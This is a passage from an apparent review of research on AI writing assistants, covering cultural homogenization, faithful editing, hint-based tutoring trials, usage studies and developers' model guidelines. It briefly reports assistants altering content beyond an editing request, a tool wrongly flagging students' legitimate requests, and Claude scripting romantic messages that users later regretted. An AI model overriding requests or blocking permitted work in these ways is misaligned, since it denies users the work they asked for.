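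The content of GPT-4o's suggestions makes a drift toward American style plausible. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Indian participants chose sushi in three texts written with AI and in none written alone. They could still write about Indian subjects with AI, but some descriptions became more generic. One participant writing alone about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. A text written with AI mentioned family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

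Better grammar does not seem to be the explanation, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian texts. The email to a boss provides further evidence, since it required no mention of food or festivals. A classifier could tell Indian from American emails 82.9 percent of the time without AI and 60 percent with it, not far above guessing. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) studies whole email drafts instead of short suggestions.

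An Indian employee may find the shift toward American style useful in an email to an American manager, but has less reason to welcome it in a message to an Indian colleague, where a different level of formality may be normal. GPT-4o did adapt once people had typed enough Indian context, which suggests that writers could reduce the problem by providing such context.

### When the model has some of the author's own text

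Ghods and colleagues used two collections of stories from Reddit to test whether giving models more context restores variety to their writing. In one, up to ten people had written stories from the same short prompt, and models wrote stories from that prompt too. The models' stories were much more alike than the people's. In the other, models received the first half of each of 100 different stories and wrote the rest. The models' texts were no more alike, on average, than the human ones, and they varied more in style. The results changed little when the models received 30 or 70 percent of each story instead.

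This result challenges the idea that models always homogenize writing. Most experiments give the model little more than a topic, so it has to make most of the choices itself. But the two tests differed in more than how much context the model got. Stories that begin from 100 different openings will differ even if a model finishes them all in much the same way. Some signs of homogenization also remained. The models' texts still repeated three-word phrases more than people's did, and the models wrote fewer stories with a negative mood.

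The study was a class project, and the researchers note that they learned more about flaws in the similarity measures than about homogenization in general. They can show only that context reduced homogenization below what those measures could detect.

In van Nuenen's study, the models had each author's entire story and still made the stories more alike in style. The difference may come from the task, since continuing a story calls for matching the existing text, while improving one calls for changing it. If so, supplying the author's own material protects variety in content better than variety in style. A sample of the person's writing may help with style. In the cover-letter task described earlier, Zhang and colleagues noticed that suggestions made without a sample often repeated the instructions or used stock words such as "leverage", while suggestions made with one followed its style more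 closely.

Eulogies should therefore vary more if each mourner first describes what their father cooked, fixed and complained about, though the sentences may still have a similar rhythm. Sounding like other tenants is mostly harmless for the tenant, since an official who handles complaints may prefer a standard letter.

### Faithful editing

An assistant that changes a columnist's argument when asked to fix the grammar has failed to follow the request. Developers who correct this fault override no one's choice, because the columnist asked only for grammar fixes. That is very different from building an assistant that insists on asking the columnist to reconsider the argument. The columnist is entitled to an unchanged argument whether or not using the assistant affects their memory or skill.

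The same reasoning applies to some changes of style, but not all. If the tenant asks for a letter that sounds more official, the assistant should remove contractions and chatty phrases, which will make the letter resemble many others. If the son asks only for help with spelling, the assistant should leave his contractions alone. A request to "improve this" is harder to interpret. It gives the assistant some freedom to change wording and order, but hardly permission to reverse a conclusion or turn a suspicion into an accusation.

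To judge faithfulness, developers would need to compare the draft and the revision sentence by sentence, looking for changes to negations, numbers, words such as "perhaps", and who did what to whom. A single similarity score for the whole text would hide a sentence whose meaning had been reversed. An assistant could also mark every change so that the columnist can reject any of them, but this would not be enough, since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study usually left the AI's paragraphs as they were. The researchers also automatically selected the most faithful of several drafts, which requires nothing from the writer.

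Occasionally an editor cannot correct a sentence without knowing what it means. If the columnist writes that the minister told an aide "that she had misled parliament", the assistant cannot tell who misled parliament. It can leave the sentence as it is and ask who "she" is, as a human copy editor would. The question helps the assistant do the edit it was asked to do, and the columnist can answer it in a word.

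An assistant correcting a text also has to decide what counts as an error. For example, "do the needful" is an established expression in Indian English. If an Indian writer asks only for grammar corrections and the assistant replaces the phrase, it changes the writer's style without fixing a mistake.

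## Experiments that compare finished text with guided help

Faithful editing gives the columnist everything they asked for. The student's request is harder, because an assistant can do exactly what "write my essay" says and leave the student nothing to practise. Developers have to choose between kinds of help, so comparing people who have AI with people who don't is of limited use here. Some experiments directly compare kinds of help by assigning people to full answers, hints, or a chatbot they may use only after trying alone.

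### Hints and answers in mathematics classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on set problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but withheld the solution, or with only their notes and textbook. The scores below are adjusted for students' earlier grades.

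| Average score out of 100 | Notes and textbook | Ordinary chatbot | Tutoring version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

News reports usually describe the harm in this trial as 17 percent, which is the fall in exam scores from 32.1 to 26.7, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The tutoring version removed almost all of that harm. It more than doubled practice scores but produced no visible gain on the exam, where the results are consistent with anything from a three-point loss to a two-point gain.

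In the fraction experiments described earlier, people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers, but they chose which to ask for, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Random assignment removes that problem here. It is still unclear how much the hints themselves mattered, because the researchers also gave the tutoring version the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time when asked for it.

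Wrong answers might have misled the students. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* tested this by examining the problems the chatbot most often got wrong. Its reasoning errors lowered students' practice scores but did not significantly affect their scores on the matching exam problems. The students' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?", and they had probably copied its answers without absorbing the reasoning, correct or not.

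The students misjudged their own learning. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than other students, and those with the tutoring version wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. A developer who relied on users' ratings would have missed the ordinary chatbot's harm and credited the tutoring version with a benefit it did not have.

### Trying alone first

Wong and Qiu (2026), in *Think first, ChatGPT later*, found a benefit from guided help, whereas the mathematics trial had found only that it did no harm. They asked 196 university students to improve a product. Some worked alone, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and some had to produce their own ideas before using ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. Everyone then invented a product without help.

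Students who used ChatGPT freely gave the most creative solutions to the first task, but on the second, unaided task they did no better than students who had never had it. Students who thought about the problem before using ChatGPT were no more creative on the first task than those working alone, but they were more creative than both other groups on the second. The free users had mostly told ChatGPT to produce the solutions.

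The students who thought first were also told what to do with ChatGPT afterwards, so the order of work may not explain the whole benefit. Still, this experiment is better evidence for writing alone first than the fourth session of Kosmyna and colleagues' essay study. However, someone who needed only the first product would have done better with unrestricted help.

Advising people on how to use AI well seems to help less than organizing the task for them. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by Franco and colleagues in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto. Some had ChatGPT, some had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn, and some could only browse the web. Neither ChatGPT group scored significantly differently from the web group on an exam taken without help, and the estimate for the students who got the advice was slightly negative.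 Students with ChatGPT also attempted fewer practice questions. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a study of a programming course, students became more confident after lessons in asking AI for explanations and guidance, but exam results did not differ between conditions.

In *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), students who followed a five-step method for questioning a chatbot about construction engineering did better on tasks that required explanation, but not on tasks that only required recognizing the right answer. They also studied longer, which could account for some of the benefit.

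### Sentences, paragraphs and key points

The trials that involve writing rarely test what people can do afterwards. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues asked 131 adults to write three short argumentative texts: one alone, one with suggestions for the next sentence, and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. GPT-3 provided suggestions only when the writer asked for them.

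| Compared with writing alone | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.29 lower | 0.18 higher |
| Sense of ownership (scale of 1 to 20) | 3.7 lower | 5.7 lower |
| Satisfaction (scale of 1 to 20) | 2.1 lower | 1.9 lower |
| Reported workload | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Writing speed | No significant difference | About a fifth faster |

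Dhillon and colleagues suspect that single sentences interrupted people by making them keep switching between composing and judging. A paragraph gave them something coherent to revise. Paragraphs were most helpful to people who did not write regularly, raising the quality of their texts by about half a point. The researchers found no significant benefit for professional writers, but only about seven took part.

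The researchers call the suggestions "scaffolding", but GPT-3 supplied finished prose and the help did not decrease over time. By Wood and colleagues' definition of scaffolding, the experiment compares two amounts of substitution. Less substitution was not automatically better for the writer, since sentence suggestions reduced people's sense of ownership and made their text worse.

Dhillon and colleagues also report that quality dropped when people went from paragraph suggestions to writing alone, and they suggest that people had come to rely on the AI. Their design cannot show this, because in all three task orders, anyone who wrote alone after another task had just used paragraph suggestions. The drop may only mean that people wrote better with the suggestions than without them.

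An assistant can also supply an outline instead of prose. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) gave 47 people two writing tasks about an O. Henry short story. The AI gave a complete answer for the analytical task, and a list of key points and a proposed structure for the creative one. People who saw the complete answer wrote texts closer to the AI's in wording and sentiment. An outline may leave more of the phrasing to the writer, which would explain this result, but each form of help was used for only one task, so the task itself may have made the difference.

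### A limit of three prompts

Another way to leave work to the writer is to limit the help. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) had 24 students write an essay on whether students should choose college courses by interest or by job prospects. They randomly assigned eight students to write without a chatbot and eight to have unlimited use of one. The other eight could send it three prompts, and it replied with general guidance of at most 100 words.

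Five of the eight students with limited access to the chatbot said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. If the limits had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about three times in ten. The other six students with unlimited access were unsure, while one student with limited access said no. Average marks were almost identical in the three groups, at 88 to 89 percent. Students without the chatbot finished soonest, in 22.5 minutes on average, and those with unlimited access took 30.4.

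Christenson and colleagues also conclude that rationing made students more strategic, because the students spent a larger share of their prompts on major revisions. But that category included requests to rewrite the whole essay, which take little strategy. The number, length and content of the replies were all limited at once, so even a much larger trial of this design could not show which limit mattered. The students wrote nothing afterwards without the chatbot. The study is a good reason to run a proper trial of rationed help, but it provides very little evidence about the effects of rationing.

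### Making people think before they see the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts people so that they have to reason before going on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such features on 214 people doing writing tasks with AI, such as analysing a set of product reviews.

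The assistant produced a plan and a draft. Before reading the draft, one group of participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance (accepting AI output that people should have questioned) the most, and they did not increase mental load. Doing both brought no extra benefit and may have been worse.

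Participants nevertheless found the "what if" exercise more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar conflict in earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, where people often found the designs that best reduced overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose features by popularity could easily drop the most effective ones.

People do not dislike every obstacle, though. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), participants wanted hints first and full solutions only after an attempt. One asked for an option to see the answer, "but not from the beginning". Participants in Dhillon and colleagues' study were most satisfied with the text they had written without AI. Whether friction annoys people probably depends on whether they want to learn something or finish a task.

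Forcing questions also differ from hints in what they protect. Ghosh and colleagues measured how well people judged a draft in front of them, but did not test whether they later wrote better alone. A question about assumptions might help a tenant catch a false statement in a letter without teaching them anything about writing one.

### How guided help works

*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) describes what education researchers call the assistance dilemma as the tension between supporting learners and withholding help so that they learn. A problem from the Turkish trial shows how a guided exchange can address this tension. Students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0.

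If a student asked for the answer, the tutoring version was to ask what the student had done so far. A student who had done nothing got a question about the slopes of parallel lines. Once the student had said that they are equal and worked out that the slope is 2/3, the remaining job was to put the slope and the point into an equation:

y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0

The chatbot could point out a mistake or suggest the next step, and it gave more information if the student was still stuck. It was never to give the full solution.

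Attempting a problem before getting any help makes students recall what they know and shows the tutor where they are stuck. A student who gets the slope wrong needs different help from one who has the right slope but can't write the equation.

Partial answers work by leaving a step for the student to do. A hint about parallel lines removes one obstacle, but the student still has to find the slope and use it. The hint must suit the student, since one that contains the whole method is effectively an answer, and one that assumes too much knowledge is useless to a beginner. Software can also adjust the difficulty of the task. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* reports on a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools, where every student had an AI tutor. Students whose problems were chosen for them individually by an algorithm scored 0.15 standard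 deviations higher in the exam than students who did a standard sequence.

Questions suit writing better than hints do, because an essay has no hidden solution for the assistant to reveal in stages. Questions direct the writer to something they skipped, such as an unstated assumption or an obvious objection. Mirończuk cites a proposal by Sarkar, one of Ghosh's co-authors, that a model should act as a "provocateur" rather than a secretary, exposing assumptions and offering counterarguments. But a question such as "Have you considered how much debt arts students have?" still carries an opinion and gives the student an argument, just as a suggested sentence would.

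Delay makes help less convenient, so people have more reason to try on their own. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people asked for AI help with logic puzzles more often when each request cost them less. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month trial in which more than 200 chess-club students trained with an AI that offered tips at moments it chose. A randomly selected group could also ask for help whenever they liked, including the best next move. This group improved by 30 percent, compared with 64 percent for the students without that option, and a difference remained weeks later.

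Students who could ask for the best move did so sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking every three or four moves. They told interviewers that they knew this would hurt their play. Hamsa Bastani, who worked on both this trial and the Turkish one, suggests either capping requests or adding a 30-second wait before a hint. The chess trial tested neither, but it does show that offering an answer button can undo much of the benefit of good guidance.

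Guided help should end with fading, the gradual withdrawal of support. An assistant might give a student an outline for the first essay, only questions for the second, and comments on a finished draft for the third. None of the writing trials described here did this. The printed instructions for the Turkish tutor included giving more help to students who struggled, but not reducing help from one session to the next. All these students lost their help at once when the exam began. Developers now sell study modes based on hints, but *Beyond Access* (2026) notes that controlled classroom evidence about later unaided work is still limited.

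### The student's essay, answered in two ways

Suppose a student pastes in Christenson and colleagues' question about interests and job prospects. An ordinary assistant can return a finished essay within seconds, while a guided assistant might first ask which side the student leans toward and why. The student might answer that people should study what interests them, because a cousin chose accounting for the salary and dropped out after a year.

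The assistant then asks what the student would say to someone who has to repay a large loan. After some thought, the student answers that dropping out is expensive too, so interest in the subject matters even to people who worry about money. The assistant points out that this reply is stronger than the original reason and suggests building the essay around it. It offers two orders for the argument. The student picks one and writes a draft. The assistant comments that the second paragraph generalizes from one cousin's experience.

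| Job | Left to the student by the finished essay | Left to the student by the guided exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas | Nothing | Supplying the example and answering the objection |
| Taking a position | Accepting or rejecting the essay's position | Stating a view and revising it |
| Ordering the material | Nothing | Choosing between two orders |
| Phrasing | Changing words here and there | Writing every sentence |
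| Correcting | Checking facts | Finding better evidence and fixing the draft |

The guided exchange gives the student practice in testing an argument. But the assistant still did some of the thinking, because it raised the objection and identified the stronger reason. If it always does so, the student may never learn to look for objections. Fading would matter here. For example, the assistant could later ask the student to name the best objection before offering one.

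Lira and colleagues' cover-letter experiment showed that people can learn from a good example, and a student who studied a finished essay closely might learn more than one who answered the assistant's questions with a few careless words. Finished text and guided help can also be combined. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a trial with researchers at Bocconi University in which students produced better and more coherent work when they could use ChatGPT. Training in causal reasoning had a separate, complementary effect. A useful next experiment would test whether students who wrote their own argument first and then read a finished essay on the same question learned more than students who did only one of these.

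### When the tool decides what to delegate

Guided help goes wrong when the assistant misjudges which work the student should do. Fan and colleagues studied this problem with ChatWise, a browser extension that monitors a student's conversation with ChatGPT and comments on the prompts, for example with a question about what the student has already considered. In a workshop, 18 graduate students either reviewed a research paper or solved programming problems, first with ChatGPT alone and then with ChatWise added.

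Some students liked the interruptions. One writer said that ChatWise helped them "snap out of autopilot mode". Others thought its judgments were wrong. A programmer who had finished a solution and wanted help with a small formatting error got a red warning about asking for direct assistance. Another followed ChatWise's advice to divide a problem into steps, but ChatWise then flagged the requests about each step.

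Both students had made a sensible decision about what to do themselves, and the tool treated it as a mistake. This is the paradox of agency, in which the student keeps more of the task but loses some say over which parts are worth keeping. Better memory of the conversation would have prevented these two errors, but it would not settle who should decide when a student's choice really conflicts with the tool's guidance.

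Students tended to ignore ChatWise when they wanted a complete draft, complete code, or changes to wording and format. Ignoring it may have been reasonable for wording and format, but the prompts had the least influence when students wanted a complete draft and stood to hand over the most thinking.

The students proposed remedies such as a small card they could dismiss, a separate panel for the comments, and a way to reply when the advice did not fit. These would return the decision to the user. The chess trial suggests a drawback: people who can always skip the hard part often do, even when they would rather not. Fan and colleagues did not measure learning, and their students, who had backgrounds in fields such as AI and interaction design, were unusually well prepared to criticize such a tool. Their complaints identify ways guidance can fail, but the study does not establish how often this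 happens.

### From classrooms to letters

The Turkish students were practising for an exam on nearly identical problems, their marks depended on it, and a teacher had decided what they needed to learn. The tutoring version also had the correct solution to every problem. The tenant isn't preparing for an exam, and there is no answer key for a complaint about a broken boiler. Withholding the letter would make the tenant do more work, with little use for the main benefit of guided help, which is better unaided work later.

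Dhillon and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the tenant's situation because it tested adults writing ordinary prose, and its results support fuller help. Paragraph suggestions improved the texts of people who seldom write, which may well include the tenant. Feeling less ownership of the text would matter less in a complaint than in a eulogy. The experiment used an old model and essay questions, so it's uncertain how large these effects would be today, but newer models should write better full drafts.

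Some adults, like the students, have a skill to build. The results from mathematics and chess are more relevant to a new housing officer who will answer complaints every week than to the tenant, even if both ask for a letter about the same boiler.

Another argument for thinking first is that it can improve the text even if the writer learns nothing. Tate points out in *Think First* that writers have information an AI lacks, such as their own experience and knowledge of the audience. The tenant knows when the heating failed and whether the landlord has promised a repair before, so an assistant that asks about these details will write a better letter.

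## Surveys and records of everyday use

Researchers chose the writing tasks in the experiments described so far, so the results can't show how often people choose to ask an assistant to write a complaint or a eulogy, or whether they regret it later. Records of real conversations, surveys and interviews give some idea of both. But the people studied this way weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so this evidence is weak on cause and effect.

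### What people ask for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. Nearly 80 percent of conversations fell under the three most common topics, which were writing, practical guidance and seeking information. Writing was the most common use at work.

About 28 percent of messages concerned writing. The table shows the breakdown from Rediff's *How The World Uses ChatGPT* (2025). The parts add up to 29 percent because of rounding.

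| Kind of request | Share of all messages |
|---|---|
| Editing or critiquing text the user provides | 11% |
| Personal writing and communication | 8% |
| Translation | 5% |
| Producing an argument or a summary | 4% |
| Fiction | 1% |

The columnist's request belongs in the largest group. The tenant's complaint and the son's eulogy presumably count as personal writing, and the student's essay may belong with the arguments and summaries. Personal writing is one of the smaller shares, but it would still account for about 200 million messages a day, based on the 2.5 billion in the title of United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

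United Nations University counts two-thirds of writing messages as requests to modify the user's own text. That share is probably too high, because it includes every request for an argument or summary, and a student who asks for an argument may have written nothing. Editing and translation alone make up more than half of writing requests, so the columnist is a more typical user than the student. But some of the text that people ask a chatbot to edit may have come from a chatbot.

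More recent figures are less detailed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that writing is still one of the leading uses of ChatGPT, and that people are more than twice as likely to ask it to produce something or complete a task at work as outside work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also shows that, in September 2026, a larger share of work messages than of other messages were about writing. Both sources leave out accounts managed by employers, so they probably understate how much people use ChatGPT to write at work. They also can't show whether someone who asks for a letter is more like the tenant or the new housing officer.

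### Messages people wish they had not sent

A topic label doesn't show how much of a decision the user handed over along with the writing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for cases where users handed over decisions. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

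They looked for conversations that might lead people to believe something false, to adopt moral judgments that were not their own, or to act against their values. They call the third risk "action distortion". In one of their examples, a person who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates the person's position, the person has acted against their own values, even though they understood the issue and knew what they thought.

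By this standard, a user who delegates the writing loses nothing as long as the text expresses what they mean. Losing a skill doesn't count as a harm in itself. Sharma and colleagues compare it to losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. The tenant's letter would easily meet this standard, but the standard is a poor way to judge the student's essay.

Severe cases of each risk occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. When the researchers included moderate cases, they found at least one of the three risks in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 percent of those about software development. Their closer analysis of action distortion used about 13,000 moderate or severe cases, just under 1 percent of all the conversations.

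In the most common form of action distortion, Claude wrote a complete script and the user appeared to follow it unchanged. The scripts most often concerned personal relationships, followed by careers. In one group of conversations, people came back 50 to 100 times or more for romantic messages, and Claude told them what to write, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. A single request for a eulogy is much milder. The researchers reserved "severe" for people who handed over many decisions in several areas of life.

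About one in 5,500 conversations (0.018 percent) showed signs that someone had actually acted against their own values. About 50 of these people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives or former partners, and many regretted it immediately. The summaries include illustrative phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are not the users' exact words.

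The true rate of regret is probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say that a message went badly. But some of these users may have regretted the reply they got more than the wording they sent. The study also doesn't compare this rate with how often people regret messages they wrote themselves.

The rates also depend on how well a model can judge such conversations. In a test, Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. But the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so Claude could meet this standard and still rate many mild cases as moderate, which would inflate figures such as the 8 percent. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

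### What users' ratings miss

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average in conversations with signs that users had actually acted against their values.

The low ratings are partly circular, because the researchers looked for expressions of regret, among other signs. The high ratings are more informative. Someone who rates a message when it arrives doesn't yet know how the other person will react, or how it will feel to have sent it. In the Turkish mathematics trial, students likewise didn't notice that the ordinary chatbot had hurt their learning. Training an assistant on immediate ratings could therefore encourage scripts that some users later regret.

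However, high ratings are not evidence of harm. Most of these users may have received a message they were glad to send. The researchers also had no data on how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, people had become more willing to confide in them, or different people had started leaving ratings.

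### Four types of reliance

Many surveys measure how often people use AI. By that measure, a columnist who has AI proofread every article is as reliant as a student who has AI write every essay. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, tried to distinguish such cases. At a public US university, 382 undergraduates rated how much they agreed with 20 statements about how they used AI for academic writing. Hossain assigned each student to the type of reliance on which they scored highest.

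| Type | How the student uses AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | For chosen purposes, while checking the output and keeping control | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | For limited jobs such as outlining or rephrasing | 30.9% |
| Dialogic | As a thinking partner, over several rounds | 30.4% |
| Dependent | For whole writing tasks, with little checking | 4.5% |

Only 17 students were classed as dependent users, which may understate how many hand over whole essays. Students may not want to admit that they accept AI text "with minimal revision", the wording used in one of the statements. A student who sometimes delegates an entire essay but more often asks for rephrasing would also count as instrumental rather than dependent.

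Students who scored high on the instrumental type usually scored high on the dialogic type too (a correlation of 0.77), and Hossain acknowledges that the statistics do not support treating the two as separate. It may be safer to say that about a third of the students mainly used AI selectively and critically, three-fifths used it more freely, and a few admitted to depending on it.

Strategic users reported the worst writing outcomes and dependent users some of the best. Hossain argues, convincingly, that this result comes from a flaw in the questions. They asked whether students used AI to achieve things such as clarity or originality, so a student who achieved them without AI would score low. But the survey did not measure anyone's writing, so it can't support Hossain's suggestion that strategic users write or think better.

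Students who knew more about AI were much less likely to be dependent than strategic. This is weak support for teaching students about AI, because the two measures overlap. Knowledge of AI included being able to detect errors in its output, and strategic use included checking that output. The size of the difference is also very uncertain, because only 17 students were dependent.

Hossain's questionnaire also had no category for people who avoid AI. In written answers, 47 of 361 students (13 percent) said they avoided it on principle. These students refused because of ethical commitments, and many students raised concerns about the environment, so an assistant that protects its users' thinking would not address their objections.

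### What students say about their thinking

In Hossain's interviews, a student called Destiny said she saw her grades rise and realized "I wasn't actually learning anything". Some students said they had moved from dependent to more strategic use over several semesters. This suggests some people correct their own reliance without help from an assistant, although Hossain did not follow students over time to check.

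The Swiss students in Favero and colleagues' study expressed similar worries more often, linking reliance on AI to reduced thinking in 39 of the 49 essays (80 percent). One wrote of no longer feeling "the need to actually engage my brain", because AI would always do the task faster and better. Eight students described ways AI could deepen thinking.

The 80 percent figure depends heavily on the question. Students were responding to the prompt "Does using AI change what it means to learn?", which invites them to discuss thinking. Because these were school essays, some students may also have written what they expected a teacher to approve of. In Hossain's survey, only 12 of 361 students (3.3 percent) mentioned worries about offloading their thinking in a short written answer. The two groups also differed in age and country, but the contrast suggests that many students will agree that AI can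 weaken thinking without giving this much thought when they use it.

Students' accounts deserve weight because students can report whether they made an effort, but they are less reliable about what that effort would have taught them. In Lira and colleagues' cover-letter experiment, most people wrongly predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI. The essays show what these students fear and want, but not how much ability any of them lost.

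### A correlation of −0.68

A widely cited survey of 666 adults in the United Kingdom, including students, specialists and managers, found a correlation of −0.68 between use of AI tools and critical-thinking performance (Gerlich, 2025, as reported by Hossain). People who used AI tools more tended to perform worse. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring −0.68 gives 0.46, so differences in AI use could statistically account for about 46 percent of the variation in critical-thinking performance.

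That is a strong relationship, but it doesn't show that AI caused anyone to think less well. People who find critical thinking difficult may turn to AI more often. A third factor, such as age or education, may also affect both. Gerlich collected the data at one point in time and relied on people's own reports, and he notes that this design can show correlation but not causation.

How strong would a third factor have to be? If it alone produced the link, its correlation with AI use multiplied by its correlation with critical thinking would have to equal −0.68:

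0.85 × (−0.80) = −0.68

Few single factors are that closely tied to both AI use and thinking skill, but several weaker ones could combine. Weaker thinkers' greater use of AI could also strengthen the correlation, as could errors in how people report their own habits.

Gerlich also found that cognitive offloading statistically explained part of the relationship. People who use AI may offload more and therefore practise thinking less. The result fits equally well with people who practise thinking less offloading more and therefore using AI more, because a single survey cannot show which came first.

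The size of the correlation is another reason for caution. If half the people in a survey used AI and half did not, a correlation of −0.68 would mean a gap of about 1.9 standard deviations between the two groups. The losses in the randomized experiments described earlier were between about 0.2 and 0.7 standard deviations, and some experiments found gains. Years of heavy use might do more damage than one session, but a survey taken once cannot establish whether they do.

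### People who find protection tiring

Most users have never tried an assistant designed to protect their thinking. People with cognitive impairment are an exception, because their doctors and families often choose tools with such features. For *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues studied 45 people aged 60 or over who had used such tools, interviewing 31 of them and speaking to doctors or relatives about the other 14. The tools were mostly for health questions, memory training, daily reminders and companionship, not for writing.

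Some features closely resembled the guided help that researchers have tested on students. One woman's app never gave her an answer immediately, but first asked whether she had eaten and when. She said she thought more slowly now but could still remember some things. A man who had lost his medicine remembered where it was after an assistant asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before.

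Other people found the same kind of questioning exhausting. One man said the tool kept asking him questions when he was already tired, until he no longer wanted to use it. He wanted to chat and get information "like a normal person". A woman who faced extra steps, other people's involvement and limits on chatting said "these accessibility designs themselves are big barriers". She could originally have done some of the tasks herself.

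People also objected to losing control over decisions they felt able to make. One tool required a relative's face scan before a man could change the time of a reminder. Another man, whose assistant kept telling him to consult his family, said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Meng and colleagues found such tensions among almost all participants with mild impairment and many of those with moderate impairment.

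The interviews show that a question can help one person think but lead another with the same diagnosis to stop using the tool, which then can't protect that person's thinking. Because the 45 people interviewed were recruited through hospitals and health centres, the interviews can't show how common these complaints are among people who ask an assistant for a letter. A healthy columnist would also find it easier to ignore an unwanted question.

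The accounts of people with severe impairment contained hardly any such complaints. One caregiver said of a woman in her care that she "just does whatever she's told". Meng and colleagues warn against taking the lack of complaints as a sign that the design suited these users, because they may have adapted, left the difficult steps to a caregiver, or lost the ability to explain what bothered them.

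## Developers' rules for their models and tests of how models behave

The company that trains an assistant decides much of how it treats users. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both use them in training. Neither company wants its assistant to make a tenant who asks for a letter write it himself. Both also want their models to consider users' longer-term interests, which leaves open what an assistant should do when a student asks it to write something.

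### Reliance that a person would endorse

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from Claude. They generally prefer cultivating good judgment to laying down rules, because rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. When someone gives Claude a task, they want it to consider what the person is asking for, the goal behind the request, any unstated standards, the person's right to make decisions about their own life, and their wellbeing.

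Askell and colleagues write that concern for wellbeing includes not encouraging people to rely on Claude when this isn't in their genuine interest. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The tenant is in much the same position and would probably be annoyed by a lesson in writing complaints.

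Askell and colleagues make an exception for people who have said they want to improve their abilities, and for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is against the person's interest. A student who mentions wanting to write better essays clearly qualifies. If a student pastes in only the essay question, Claude would have to guess that the essay is coursework and that the student would, on reflection, rather get the practice than save the time. Askell and colleagues give the example of emotional support, which Claude should provide while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. By analogy, Claude could write the essay and offer to help plan the next one.

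Whether or not the standard is sound, it is hard to apply to a single message, because Claude may see only one of the essays a student gets help with. Many students would approve of having had help with one essay in a bad week, but not with all forty in a degree.

Askell and colleagues also warn repeatedly against paternalism. They want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and they think an unhelpful answer has real downsides, even if it is sometimes justified. They describe moralizing as disrespectful and supporting a person's growth as a sign of care. If Claude asks a student about the essay's argument, the question could come across as moralizing or as care, depending on how Claude asks and whether the student can easily decline.

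Their guidance on editing is more definite. Someone who asks Claude to improve an essay's flow probably doesn't want radical changes, so changing the content would mean reading the request too liberally. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Following this guidance, Claude would correct the columnist's grammar, leave the argument unchanged and perhaps point out a doubtful date.

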